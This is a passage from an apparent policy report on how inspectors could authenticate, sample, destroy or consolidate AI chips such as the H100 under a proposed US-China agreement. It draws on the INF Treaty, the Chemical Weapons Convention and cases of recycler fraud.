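In a procedure called attestation, the inspector's computer sends the chip a new random number, so that a recording of an earlier reply would be useless. The chip returns a signed report on its firmware that includes this number. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a security analysis of the H100, describes the checks that follow. The computer verifies a chain of five certificates that ends with Nvidia's own, checks with an Nvidia service whether any of them has been revoked, and uses the chain to confirm the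 signature. It then compares the report's 64 measurement records with the values that genuine firmware should give.

Passing attestation shows that the chip is a genuine H100 and identifies which one, so nobody can claim payment for the same chip twice. It doesn't show that the rest of the card is original. In *GPU authenticity*, a thread on Nvidia's developer forum, the owner of two second-hand H100s asked whether an unexpected device number and odd stickers meant that they were counterfeit. The reply was that attestation could confirm the chip but would still succeed if someone had moved it from another type of module. A surrender program can mostly ignore this limitation, because the chip is the part that matters.

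Attestation requires a working chip and a host processor with matching security features, so it is easiest to run in the data center before anyone unplugs the hardware. Chips that arrive loose would need test benches. If each bench held eight chips and took half an hour per batch, a hundred benches running around the clock could test a million chips in about 26 days, within the 120 days that MIRI's draft allows.

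The procedure's main weakness is political, since every signature ultimately depends on an American company's certificate. China might suspect Nvidia of certifying dummy chips so that the United States could claim to have retired more than it had. Nvidia could address this by giving both governments, before negotiations began, a fixed list of the public keys of every chip it had sold, so that certificates issued later would not be accepted. Inspectors could then run the check offline, an option that Nertney says Nvidia will provide, although they might miss recent revocations. Much of the underlying system is proprietary, and *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* warns that this makes it harder for outsiders to verify its security.

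**X-ray imaging.** Electronics companies already use X-rays to find bad solder joints and counterfeit parts. An image would immediately reveal a missing processor or a piece of plastic in its place, and it would distinguish a B200, which has two large pieces of silicon, from an H100, which has one. Telling an H100 from an A100 would take more care. The H100's main piece of silicon measures 814 square millimeters and the A100's measures 826, and the 80-gigabyte versions of both have five functioning memory stacks. Inspectors would have to compare finer details, such as the pattern of solder connections, with those of a chip they knew to be genuine.

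The most conclusive check is to take a sample chip apart. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes how laboratories strip a chip layer by layer and scan each layer with an electron microscope. The industry already uses this method in failure analysis and patent disputes. A modern chip can have up to 100 layers, so the paper suggests saving time by stripping several copies of the chip, each down to a different layer.

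Baker and colleagues want to find hidden circuits in chips that will stay in use, which is much harder than telling one model from another. To authenticate a surrendered chip, checking a few recognizable features on one or two layers would probably be enough. Opening a chip ruins it, but that doesn't matter if officials are going to destroy it anyway. For chips that will stay in use, opening 300 worth $35,000 each would cost about $10.5 million, or 0.03% of the value of a million chips.

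*Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) concludes that no single technique gives enough protection against tampering during manufacture, and recommends stronger checks for the most critical chips. The same approach makes sense for surrendered chips. Inspectors could run the first three checks on every working chip and save X-rays and dissection for random samples and chips that don't work.

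### Keeping an accepted chip from changing

Inspectors can also detect a swap after acceptance by repeating attestation just before disposal, because a replacement chip could not sign with the original's key. Older chips have no such key, but inspectors may be able to recognize them by how long they take to reach different parts of their memory, which varies with tiny manufacturing differences. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) proposes using these timings to identify individual cards. Inspectors could compare timings from acceptance and disposal to check that the chip is the same one, though the timings cannot establish who made it. The proposed method would need testing against people trying to defeat it.

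For chips that no longer work, inspectors would have to rely on tamper-evident seals, detailed photographs and continuous surveillance. The Justice Department says cameras recorded Sun and a broker preparing the replica servers before the Commerce Department's inspection. The footage could have stopped the deception only if an independent observer had been watching live.

### Why dead chips are the hard case

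A chip that doesn't run cannot complete a speed test or sign a random number, so inspectors lose their two best inexpensive checks. The chip may also be dead for innocent reasons, because AI chips do fail. Meta reported in 2024 that faulty chips or memory had interrupted a 54-day training run on 16,384 H100s more than 200 times. That rate is equivalent to about 9% of the chips failing per year, although many probably worked again after a restart or repair. If only 1% of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 were dead, inspectors would have 200,000 to examine.

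heise online's *Almost perfect forgery* shows how convincing a dead fake can be. An American repair specialist known as Tony received a broken RTX 4090 that had an older chip on its board, a combination that could never have worked. Its short circuits are often a sign that someone has removed a card's processor and memory, but the board showed none of the usual traces of that, and even Tony, who can transplant chips between cards, did not notice the forgery at first. Under a microscope, Tony found a spot of glue and some missing parts. The small capacitors around the chip showed that it belonged to the previous generation, despite its new label. Tony concluded that only a factory could have done such good work.

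The maker's records matter most here because they contain information that can't be obtained from a dead chip. They can show which model left the factory under a given serial number and which components that production batch should contain. A data center's fault logs can show whether the chip deteriorated over several months or worked normally until the week its owner surrendered it.

X-rays or dissection can confirm that a dead chip is an H100, but they usually can't show which H100 it is. An owner could therefore keep a working chip and surrender a dead one from a scrap dealer in its place, so inspectors need to know what happened to other dead H100s. Nvidia's records of returned, replaced and scrapped chips would help them rule out such a swap. If the company or its contractors threw away failed chips without recording their numbers, examining the surrendered chip could not fully make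 up for the missing records.

Technicians could get some dead chips working for long enough to test them. NVIDIA has added a way to repair memory channels on certain H100-generation chips, partly to avoid unnecessary returns. Inspectors should X-ray every chip that can't be revived and withhold credit until its history matches the records. They should also compare failure rates between owners and ask for an explanation if, for example, a company declares 20% of its chips dead when similar companies declare 3%.

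### Older Nvidia chips and other makers

Identity checks cover only part of the stock because Nvidia introduced the necessary security hardware with the Hopper generation, which includes the H100. A100s and V100s don't have it. Nvidia's *Blackwell Single GPU Attestation Example* confirms that the procedure is the same for Blackwell, the generation after Hopper. The H800 and H20, which Nvidia designed for China under American export rules, also support the security mode that attestation relies on, according to Nvidia's *Trusted Computing Solutions Release Notes*. Inspectors could therefore authenticate many of the Nvidia chips in China, including smuggled H100s, without relying on Chinese records.

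Google designs its TPUs and has kept most of them in its own data centers, so it would be vouching for the same chips it was surrendering. Its suppliers Broadcom and TSMC could provide an outside check, because they have their own records of how many they delivered.

American inspectors would be reluctant to trust a Chinese chipmaker's keys or its account of what it had produced, but they could check the speed of chips such as Huawei's Ascend line independently. Baker and colleagues suggest checking a suspect maker's specifications approximately, by comparing its chips with known ones, or precisely, by opening chips to work out how many operations they perform per clock cycle. A program that gave credit for measured speed could therefore accept an Ascend chip.

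A chip's age is harder to verify than its speed. If the program pays only for chips made before a cut-off date, Huawei could supply new chips marked with old dates. TSMC made many of the earlier Ascend processors for an intermediary before stopping in late 2024, so its records cover part of the stock. For chips made in Chinese factories, foreign inspectors would probably need access to the factories and their production records. Ilhan and colleagues recommend neutral verification bodies, which China might accept more readily than American inspectors.

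### How many chips to examine

X-raying or opening every chip would be slow, but a random sample can reveal a great deal. If a fraction *f* of the chips are fake and inspectors examine *n* of them at random, then

chance of finding at least one fake = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If 1% of the chips are fake, each check has a 99% chance of finding no fake. The chance that 299 checks all find none is 0.99²⁹⁹, or just under 5%, so the inspectors have a 95% chance of finding at least one. For any fraction f of fakes, a 95% chance takes about 3 ÷ f checks. The last column below uses the earlier assumption that an H100 achieves half its rated speed.

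| Share of fakes | Fakes in a million chips | Checks for a 95% chance | Checks for a 99% chance | Time for that many real H100s to reach 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100,000 | 29 | 44 | 3 hours |
| 1% | 10,000 | 299 | 459 | 28 hours |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,603 | 12 days |
| 0.01% | 100 | About 30,000 | About 46,000 | 4 months |

Cutting the tolerated share of fakes to a tenth requires about ten times as many checks. If the share stays the same, the size of the stock hardly matters, and about 300 checks would be enough for 100,000 chips or for 20 million. But the danger depends on how many chips someone has kept. To have a 95% chance of detecting 1,000 fakes among 20 million chips, inspectors would need about 60,000 checks. That would be a large X-ray program, though it would cover only 0.3% of the stock.

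If 1% or more of the chips are fake, inspectors who check a random sample of 299 have at least a 95% chance of finding at least one fake. Finding none doesn't prove that every chip is real, or even that there is a 95% chance that fewer than 1% are fake.

The calculation also assumes that a check always detects a fake. If an X-ray detects only 80% of fakes, inspectors need 373 checks for the same chance of finding one when 1% of the chips are fake. The inspectors must also choose which chips to check, and only after the owner has delivered them, because an owner who knew the selection in advance could make sure those chips were real.

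A national sample can miss a single dishonest owner. Suppose one company delivers 5,000 chips, all fake, out of a national total of a million. A national sample of 299 chips would have only a 78% chance of including any of them, whereas X-raying one chip from that company's delivery would probably be enough to detect the fraud. Inspectors should therefore take some chips from every large delivery and sample dead chips separately, since fakes are probably more common among them.

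### What one fake should trigger

If inspectors find one fake among 299 chips, the true number in a million could plausibly be anywhere from about 100 to 18,000. Inspectors should stop accepting that owner's chips, withhold payment and examine everything else in the delivery. They should also trace the seller, because other customers may have bought from the same source, and look for the real chip whose serial number the fake carries. Until they find it, the accounts should list it as missing.

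Some of these owners will have bought fakes without knowing it. The technician's customer paid full price for three fake RTX 4090s, and a university that bought second-hand H100s online could make the same mistake. One fake from the university is a reason to talk to its supplier, but fifty from a government laboratory would suggest that the state is holding back real chips, and other treaty members should hear about it immediately.

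An agreement should specify these steps before the first delivery. Otherwise, a government embarrassed by a fake would have a strong incentive to call it a clerical error and delay further checks. Under MIRI's draft, either the United States or China could block a challenge inspection, so it would help if finding a fake automatically led to a wider examination.

### Comparison with nuclear warheads

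Arms-control researchers have worked for decades on a harder version of this problem. When a country agrees to dismantle a warhead, inspectors need to know that the object in the container is a real warhead. They can't open the container and look, because the design is secret and could help another country build a bomb.

Inspectors could authenticate a nuclear warhead by testing the object for a few attributes, such as whether it contains more than a certain amount of weapons-grade plutonium, or by comparing its radiation with that of a known warhead of the same type, called a template. In both cases, a sealed device called an information barrier hides the detailed measurements and shows only a green or red light. The inspectors have to trust that the device isn't rigged, and the warhead's owner has to trust that it doesn't leak the measurements. The United States, Russia and the International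 Atomic Energy Agency developed prototypes between 1996 and 2002, but no treaty has yet required inspectors to authenticate a warhead.

In 2014 the physicists Alexander Glaser and Robert Goldston and the computer scientist Boaz Barak proposed a method that avoids recording the secret. The owner loads detectors with the negative of the image that the warhead should produce. Inspectors then send neutrons through the object. If the object matches, the signal fills in the negative and leaves a uniform blank. The inspectors choose at random which detectors to use on the test object and which on a reference warhead, so the owner cannot preload one set to match a fake. Researchers later demonstrated the idea on patterns of metal cubes.

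Most AI chips don't need this much protection. Nvidia has sold millions of H100s, and a rival government could buy one and take it apart. Inspectors can get a template the same way. Owners have good reason to protect the models and customer data their chips process, but an accelerator's main memory loses its contents when the power goes off. Owners could shut the chips down before handing them over and keep the servers' storage drives.

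The secrecy argument is stronger for chips that companies make mainly for themselves. Google would not want Chinese engineers to study its latest TPU under an electron microscope, and Huawei would not want an American laboratory to study its chips either. A neutral laboratory could compare each chip with its template and report only whether they matched. The physical designs may already be less secret than companies would like, though. Baker and colleagues cite reports that much of the leading chip designers' intellectual property has been stolen.

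Finding a genuine template is difficult for both warheads and private chips. If Google or Huawei supplied the reference chip, inspectors might compare one fake with another. They would do better to choose the reference chip at random from a data center that was serving customers that day, and run a speed test on it before sending it to the laboratory.

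## Verified destruction: the INF Treaty and what it would take for chips

Once inspectors confirm that a surrendered chip is genuine, somebody has to destroy it in a way that rival governments will believe. The best model is the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed in December 1987. It banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometers. The two countries destroyed 2,692 of them in three years while inspectors from the other side watched.

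### From a list of missiles to a signed report

Under the treaty, whose text is in the State Department's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty (INF Treaty)*, the two countries first exchanged lists of how many missiles and launchers each had on November 1, 1987, and where they were. Each country updated its list after the treaty took effect in June 1988, and every six months from then on.

Inspectors then compared the lists with the missiles. In 60 days that summer, according to the Federation of American Scientists, American teams inspected 129 sites in the Soviet Union, East Germany and Czechoslovakia, and Soviet teams carried out 31 inspections of American sites. Together they recorded 7,681 missiles, launchers and other items. One team from each country also measured sample missiles of every type, and later inspectors used those measurements to identify missiles.

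Before destroying missiles, a country had to give 30 days' notice of their type and number and where it would destroy them. It had 25 days to move intermediate-range missiles to the site, in complete military units. The other country gave at least 72 hours' notice before its inspectors landed. Just before the destruction began, an inspector recorded the type and number of missiles and could look inside their launch canisters.

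The treaty's *Protocol on Procedures Governing the Elimination of the Missile Systems*, which the Federation of American Scientists reproduces, lists the permitted methods for each item. The table simplifies some of these methods.

| Item | What the owner had to do |
|---|---|
| Solid-fuel missiles (Pershing II, SS-20) | Burn or blow up the stages, then crush, burn or blow up any casing that was left |
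| Liquid-fuel missiles (SS-4) | Cut off the nozzles and cut the fuel tanks in two |
| Cruise missiles | Cut the body in two lengthwise and cut off the wings and tail |
| Nose sections | Crush or flatten, after taking out the warhead |
| Pershing II launchers | Remove the lifting mechanism and cut both it and the chassis in two |
| SS-20 launchers | Remove the lifting mechanism and cut it in two, then cut at least 0.78 meters off the back of the chassis |

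Launchers, wings and nozzles had to be cut somewhere other than at an assembly joint, because a launcher that was only unbolted could be bolted back together. Each country could also fire up to 100 missiles in the first six months instead of cutting them up, and the Soviet Union disposed of 72 SS-20s that way. Each could keep 15 disabled missiles for display.

When the work was finished, a representative of the owner and the leader of the inspection team confirmed in writing what had been destroyed. Under the inspection protocol, also on the Federation of American Scientists site, an inspector and an escort signed every measurement, and the team completed its report on the spot within four hours. Only the host country could take photographs, using the inspectors' instant camera, and each side kept a print.

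These rules helped the two sides settle small discrepancies. *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty* (Harahan 1993), the official American history, describes an inspection in Arizona where some cruise missile canisters were 20 inches shorter than those in the treaty's photographs. The Soviet inspectors suspected an undeclared model, asked about it, and accepted the explanation. Chip inspectors would have similar questions, because Nvidia sells the H100 in several forms.

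### The larger stock took the larger cut

The Soviet Union had to destroy more missiles because it had more. The site counts below come from Harahan, and the rest comes from the State Department's *Fact Sheet* (2001).

| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Missiles destroyed | 846 | 1,846 |
| Launchers destroyed | 289 | 825 |
| All items destroyed | 2,332 | 5,439 |
| Destruction sites | 4 | 8 |

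Both countries met the deadlines of 18 months for missiles with ranges up to 1,000 kilometers and three years for the rest. The Soviet Union could accept the larger cut partly because both countries would end at zero. The treaty also kept them level near the end by limiting each, after 29 months, to deployed launchers for 171 warheads, which meant no more than 57 of the Soviet Union's three-warhead SS-20s. An AI agreement could set similar interim ceilings in H100-equivalents, so that neither the United States nor China was far ahead when they destroyed their last chips.

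It also helped that both countries kept thousands of other nuclear weapons, so they could still deter an attack after giving up one class of missile. A country that destroyed its AI accelerators would have no comparable reserve.

The INF Treaty didn't require the parties to destroy the warheads. An owner could remove the nuclear device and guidance system before a missile reached the destruction site, and the United States later reused Pershing II warheads in bombs. This was tolerable because the aim was to remove missiles that could reach their targets within minutes. The same exemption would make no sense for chips, since an owner could remove and keep the processor, which is what the agreement would be meant to eliminate.

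Inspections continued for ten years after the last missile was gone. Monitors also stayed at the gates of a factory in Votkinsk, where the Soviet Union had assembled SS-20s and still made a permitted missile with a similar-looking stage. By May 2001, when the inspections ended, the United States had carried out 540 and the Soviet Union and its successor states 311, according to International Information Programs' *U.S. Envoy Welcomes Conclusion of INF Treaty Inspections* (2001). The State Department's fact sheet lists 851 American inspections, probably because someone mistook the combined total for the American one.

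The treaty itself lasted until 2019. The United States had accused Russia of violating it with a new cruise missile, which Russia denied. The United States gave notice of withdrawal that February, and the treaty lapsed six months later (Congressional Research Service, *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*, 2019). In August 2025, Russia abandoned its moratorium on deploying intermediate-range missiles (Arms Control Association, *Russia Cancels Intermediate-Range Missile Moratorium*).

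The INF Treaty eliminated the old missiles, but it no longer prevents either country from building new ones. Chip factories could replace a destroyed stock within months, so they would have to be monitored for as long as the ban lasted.

### Chemical weapons took much longer

Destroying chemical weapons was a larger job and went less smoothly. The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997, and eight countries declared about 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents between them. The convention gave them ten years to destroy everything, with a possible extension to 2012. Russia, which had the largest stock, finished in 2017, and the United States in July 2023.

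In 1985 Congress told the US Army to destroy most of its chemical weapons by 1994, at an estimated cost of $1.7 billion. The final cost was roughly $40 billion. Much of the delay came from disputes over how to destroy the weapons, because people living near the depots did not want the army to burn nerve agents there. For the last two sites, in Colorado and Kentucky, the army had to develop alternatives to incineration.

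The Chemical Weapons Convention also covered factories. Countries declared 97 chemical weapons production facilities and verifiably destroyed most of them, according to Scher and colleagues. The convention let countries convert others to peaceful uses under inspection.

Chips are far less hazardous than nerve agents, and recycling companies already shred electronics, so a chip program should avoid most of these costs. It would still need to choose its methods before the first deadline. The convention survived an eleven-year delay because inspectors could see the weapons in their depots and few people thought the United States would use them. Rivals would be less willing to accept such a delay if working H100s were sitting in a warehouse.

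### What it means to destroy a chip

No agreement has defined destruction for an AI accelerator. A chip could sensibly count as destroyed when nobody can make it, or any of its important parts, work again for less than the cost of a new one. Whether a chip meets that standard depends on which parts are important and how hard they are to reuse.

An H100 has a processor about the size of a large postage stamp, with stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) beside it. These sit on a thin slab of silicon inside one package, which is soldered to a board that supplies power and connects it to the server.

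The processor matters most because it does the arithmetic and contains the circuits for the fast links to other chips. Damaging only the board is not enough, since skilled repairers can move the processor to a new one. Salvage of the memory is also worth preventing, because memory is the most expensive component of the newer B200 and China has had trouble getting enough of it under American export controls. Removing a memory stack from a finished H100 without ruining it would be very difficult. But in 2025 the research firm SemiAnalysis reported that Chinese buyers were importing memory in cheap packages designed for easy removal, which shows how much effort people will put into obtaining it.

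Boards are useful as spare parts, and so are the separate switch chips that connect the accelerators in a server. A program that ignored the switch chips would leave part of a cluster intact. The INF Treaty dealt with the same problem by requiring the destruction of launchers as well as missiles.

The next table compares methods of destruction. It relies on the size and construction of the parts, because there seem to be no published tests of how well these methods work on AI accelerators.

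| Method | What is left | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Drilling through the processor | A dead processor, with the memory and board mostly intact | Parts can be salvaged |
| Crushing in a press | A cracked package that inspectors can still recognize | Some memory may survive if the pressure is uneven |
| Coarse shredding, to 20–40 mm | Mixed fragments | A memory stack, about 10 mm across, could come through whole |
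| Fine shredding, to 2 mm | Coarse powder | Slow, and nobody can count chips afterward |
| Smelting | Metal and slag | Nobody can count chips afterward |

Drilling is quick and cheap, and a hole through the middle of the processor would almost certainly make it unusable. A very small hole might not be enough, because these chips can work with some circuits disabled. Nvidia sells the H100 with 132 of its 144 processing blocks switched on, which lets the company use chips with minor defects. A drill bit would do much worse damage than a typical defect, since it would crack the silicon and short-circuit its power supply, but the program should still specify the hole's size and position.

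The most thorough methods also remove the evidence of what was destroyed. An inspector can recognize a crushed H100, but can't tell what two kilograms of powder used to be. Using several methods in order would solve this problem. Workers would crush each package in front of inspectors, who would record it, then shred it finely and send the powder to a smelter. The smelter would recover some gold and copper, and its records would give a second check on the weight.

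Destroying a chip with a surge of voltage would be even faster than drilling it. But the chip could look untouched afterward, and inspectors would again have to determine whether it had really been destroyed.

### Why data-destruction standards are only a partial guide

Governments already have detailed rules for destroying electronics. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology recognizes three levels of treatment for storage devices, called clear, purge and destroy. The National Security Agency requires agencies to grind solid-state drives that held classified data into particles no larger than 2 millimeters.

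These rules are meant to stop anyone from recovering data. The first two levels normally leave the drive in working order, which is fine if its owner only wants to erase files. By that standard, an H100 would hardly need destroying, since switching it off clears its main memory. A chip destruction program must instead ensure that the chip cannot compute again, regardless of what it was used for.

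The 2-millimeter limit is stricter than necessary for processors, because a small fragment of a drive can still hold readable data, whereas a fragment of a processor can't do anything. The limit is still worth borrowing because it would leave no usable memory, companies already sell machines that meet it, and two governments that distrust each other could adopt it without months of argument over the right size.

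### Broken chips count until someone certifies their destruction

Under MIRI's draft agreement, broken, defective and surplus chips count as working chips until the Coalition Technical Body, the agreement's inspection agency, arranges for their destruction to be certified. Owners may destroy chips only under supervision and by approved methods, and the agency receives a destruction certificate. Salvaging or reselling parts is forbidden unless the agency expressly allows it.

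Under the rule, chips that a company reports as failed stay on its account until inspectors have seen them destroyed. Otherwise, a company with 10,000 chips could report that 500 had failed and gone to the scrapyard, then run them somewhere else. The INF Treaty was more lenient about accidents. A country that lost a missile in one had to report the loss within 48 hours, and the other country could inspect the site.

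The agreement would therefore need a destruction service even if governments decided to keep every working chip. If 2% of 20 million chips failed permanently each year, officials would have to certify the destruction of 400,000 a year. The ban on salvage might also need an exception for smelting, since recovering gold from powdered chips is arguably salvage.

Scher and colleagues leave the approved methods and the form of the certificate to an annex that nobody has written. A useful certificate would list every chip by serial number, and by its cryptographic identity if it has one. It would also give the method, time, place and weight, and be signed by the owner's side and the inspectors, as the INF reports were.

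### Why a certificate is not enough

Electronics recyclers can cheat when nobody monitors them. Total Reclaim, a Seattle company, promised customers it would recycle their old flat screens safely. Over about seven years it secretly shipped more than 8 million pounds of them to Hong Kong and falsified records to hide this. The Basel Action Network, an environmental group, exposed the company by hiding GPS trackers in discarded screens. In 2019 a judge sentenced the two owners to 28 months in prison.

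Other companies have sent devices for disposal and later found them back on the market. In 2020 Apple sued the Canadian recycler GEEP, alleging that about 100,000 of the more than 500,000 iPhones, iPads and watches it had sent for destruction had been resold. GEEP blamed rogue employees. In 2022 Morgan Stanley paid $35 million to settle charges by American regulators after a moving company it had hired to get rid of old equipment sold thousands of devices, some of which still held customers' data.

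The temptation to steal would be much greater with AI chips, since a working H100 could be worth $20,000 or more. Theft would also be harder to discover. Apple learned of the thefts partly because many of the phones were still connecting to mobile networks, but a hidden AI cluster would give no such signal.

Inspectors would have to watch each chip until it was in pieces, not just collect certificates of destruction. They could weigh what went into the shredder and what came out. They could also add chips with hidden trackers to deliveries, much as the Basel Action Network has hidden trackers in electronic waste, so that dishonest workers wouldn't know which chips were safe to steal.

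### Ten million chips in a year

The parties to the INF Treaty disposed of 7,771 missiles, launchers and other items in three years, or about seven a day. Destroying ten million accelerators in a year of 250 working days would mean destroying 40,000 a day. The table shows one way to reach that rate.

| Quantity | Assumption or result |
|---|---|
| Sites | 20 |
| Chips per site per day | 2,000 |
| Destruction lines per site | 4 |
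| Working hours per day, in two shifts | 16 |
| Chips per line per hour | About 31 |
| Time for each chip | Just under 2 minutes |

Two minutes is enough to scan a serial number, photograph the chip, crush it and drop it into a shredder. Each line might need two inspectors, one to check the chips' identities and one to watch the machines. Each site might need another four to guard the store and keep records. That makes 12 inspectors per site on each shift, or 480 in all. Adding 50% to cover leave, illness and travel brings the total to 720. That number would double if two foreign governments each insisted on a full team.

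A force of 720 inspectors would be modest. Harahan reports that before the INF Treaty took effect, American officials expected its inspections and escorts to require up to 400 people and more than $120 million a year. That is about $300,000 per person, or some $800,000 in today's money. At that rate, 720 inspectors would cost nearly $600 million, or about $60 for each chip destroyed. Compensation at $20,000 a chip would cost more than 300 times as much.

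Shredding capacity should not be a problem either. If each accelerator weighs 2 kilograms with its heat sink, a site would handle 4 tonnes a day, a small load for an industrial shredder. Fine shredders are slower, so workers would probably remove the heat sinks and boards first and grind only the chip packages.

Removing the chips from their servers could take more labor than destroying the chips. At eight chips per server, ten million chips would fill 1.25 million servers. If a technician needed two hours to remove the chips from each server, the job would occupy about 1,250 technicians for a year. The hundred test benches described earlier, running around the clock, would need about 260 days to check that all ten million chips are genuine.

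At the largest data centers, it would be better to shred the chips on site. Moving 40,000 chips a day would mean trucking out 5,000 servers weighing about 650 tonnes, and chips could be stolen from any truckload. On-site destruction would also shorten the chain of custody, the record of who held each chip, because the chips would only move within the building.

The estimate leaves out the months needed to agree on methods, build the lines and train the inspectors. It also assumes chip factories have stopped production. If they kept producing at their 2026 pace, they would add about three times as much computing power during the year as the program destroyed, counting each destroyed chip as one H100.

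### The missiles that nobody declared

American inspectors watched the Soviet Union destroy all 239 SS-23 missiles it had declared, the last in October 1989. In March 1990, East Germany announced that it was destroying SS-23s of its own. As the Arms Control Association's *Bulgaria, Slovakia Still Hold SS 23s* (1997) explains, the Soviet Union had given 72 of the missiles to East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria before it signed the treaty. The Soviet Union argued that it had not broken the treaty, because the missiles were no longer its own and its allies had not signed. The United States accused it of negotiating in bad faith.

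The list omitted 72 of the 311 missiles (23%), even though nothing had gone wrong at the destruction sites and the inspectors' reports were accurate. American teams had visited East Germany and Czechoslovakia in 1988, but the treaty let them inspect only the declared sites there. The missiles became known because East Germany's government had changed.

In his speech *The SS-23 Issue*, Hyde (1990), a Republican congressman who distrusted arms control, adds that American intelligence had little basis for questioning the Soviet figures. In 1988 the Pentagon estimated only that there were more than 75 SS-23s. The Soviet Union first declared 200 and later 239, and the United States accepted both numbers.

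Syria's chemical weapons are a similar but worse case. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which inspectors confirmed had been destroyed. But in 2017 international investigators found that the Syrian government had used sarin, a nerve agent, against the town of Khan Shaykhun.

Sales records should let governments estimate a rival's chips more accurately than the United States could estimate Soviet missiles, though the estimates would be least accurate for smuggled chips and chips made in China. If a country declared a million H100s, destroyed them all in front of inspectors, and held back chips in the same proportion as the Soviet SS-23s, it would have about 300,000 left. On the assumptions used earlier, those chips could complete a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP, a thousand times the limit in MIRI's draft, in less than six weeks.

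## Keeping chips in monitored data centers instead of destroying them

MIRI's draft agreement would destroy only broken or unwanted chips. Owners would keep the rest in data centers open to inspectors and could still use them for permitted work. Consolidating chips this way is much cheaper than destroying them and easier for owners to accept. But a government that expelled the inspectors would still have its chips.

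### What MIRI's draft requires

Article V of the draft applies to any covered chip cluster, meaning a set of chips with more computing speed or memory than 16 H100s. Chips count as one set if they are in the same place, work on the same task, or exchange more than 25 gigabits per second between machines. Three ordinary eight-chip H100 servers in one building therefore qualify, even if no cable connects them.

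Each country would have 120 days to find its clusters and bring them into facilities it has declared to the agreement's inspection agency. It would also submit a register by the same deadline and update it at least every 90 days. The register would list each cluster's location, the type and number of its chips, their serial numbers where available, and the links between them. Splitting a cluster into groups of 16 to escape the rule would be a violation, and so would rotating chips among sites.

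Foreign inspectors would accompany domestic officials during the moves and compare the chips with the inventories. The draft suggests inspectors should be able to reach every site within 12 hours from an international airport. Once the chips were in place, a country would have to give 14 days' notice before moving any of them. The agency would have to approve the move, and inspectors could watch it. In an emergency, the country could move chips first and report the move as soon as practicable.

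Owners could keep running existing models. A training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and anything larger would be illegal. Further training of models that existed before the agreement would have a lower limit of 10²³ FLOP. Many of those models are already public, so Scher and colleagues try to limit how much people can improve them rather than stop their use.

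### Converting large sites and moving small ones

A large data center would stay where it is. Inspectors would check its racks against the register and set up monitoring. The owner would keep the title, the staff and most of the customers. Because the government would not take the chips, it would probably owe little compensation.

Small clusters are harder to handle. A university with 200 H100s might have to move its 25 servers to a larger facility and use them over the internet. A country could instead declare the university's server room, since Article V does not require every small cluster to move. But the article forbids countries from spreading their chips over more sites than inspectors can cover, and the agency could demand further consolidation.

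The larger facilities may not have room for these chips. Scher and colleagues accept that countries might need to build more capacity, which would take longer than finding the chips. Colossus drew about 1.5 kilowatts per chip, including cooling. At that rate, moving just a tenth of the 3.4 million H100-equivalents held by smaller and unknown owners would require about 500 megawatts, well over the 300 megawatts that Colossus used. No one could build that much capacity in 120 days, so many of these chips would probably spend months switched off in storage.

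Scher and colleagues also consider a staged version, in which countries would declare and consolidate sites with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents in the first 10 days, those with more than 10,000 in the next 30, and smaller ones later. This would let inspectors start with the easiest sites, but it would also give anyone with a small cluster several more weeks to hide it.

### Plan A's chip rules

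Plan A would also keep chips in use, but it would let AI advance slowly instead of halting it. The plan comes from the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario published in July 2026. In the scenario, the United States and China make a deal in 2029, open AI research to public view and delay superintelligence until 2040. *AI 2040* recommends this course but does not predict that governments will follow it.

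The blogger Scott Alexander wrote parts of the scenario and summarizes it in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*. Under the deal, the two governments would take joint control of new chip production, find the existing chips, and move them all to licensed data centers called "whitesites", which each government could audit. Monitoring technology for these sites would take one to two years to develop.

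Under the rules described in Scott Alexander's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* (Astral Codex Ten), chip factories, their customers and data centers would register and accept inspections, and customers would need permission to resell chips. Data centers that train AI would publish basic facts such as the size of their training runs, and prove that they were running the code they claimed. Eventually, the chips would carry cryptographic software that let either government halt them at any time. Cruder kill switches would serve until that software was ready. Alexander compares this system to American controls on medicines such as Xanax, and guesses that it would raise chip prices by a few percent.

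Alexander says the AI Futures Project expects the governments to locate 98.5% of existing chips, which looks optimistic for China. China had about 1.8 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, including Epoch AI's median estimate of 660,000 smuggled ones. To meet the target, inspectors could miss only about 27,000 of the total. Even if they found every legal chip, they could miss only 4% of the smuggled ones. The target would be easier to reach in 2029 if governments began tracking new chips well before then, because today's smuggled chips would be a small part of the stock.

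The AI Futures Project calculates that a hidden project using the missing 1.5% would need more than a decade to build AI that gave it a decisive advantage. Yet 27,000 H100s could complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in under four months. The decade is so much longer because it includes all the research needed to get from today's AI to something that could overpower a rival, while the four months covers a single training run using methods the developer already has. Anyone who thinks that one large run could be dangerous will find the missing 1.5% much more worrying than the AI Futures Project does.

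### The case for keeping the chips

People and companies could go on using existing AI models under either plan. This is the greatest advantage of consolidation, and it makes the other advantages possible. Google, for example, would have much less reason to fight a rule that let it keep its chips and serve its customers than one that required the chips to be destroyed.

Governments would also save most of the purchase price. If the world's chips were in 500 large sites with ten inspectors at each, monitoring would cost $4 billion a year, based on the INF Treaty's cost of about $800,000 per inspector in today's money. That is about 1% of what it would cost to buy the 2025 stock at $20,000 per H100-equivalent. The number of sites is a guess, but monitoring that many is manageable, since the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) already monitors more than 700 nuclear facilities.

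Consolidation also lets governments change their policy later. They could relax the rules if AI turned out to be less dangerous than they had feared, or destroy the chips if the monitoring proved inadequate. Scher and colleagues point out that chips in known locations are easier to disable if a country persists in violating the agreement.

### Cheating in place

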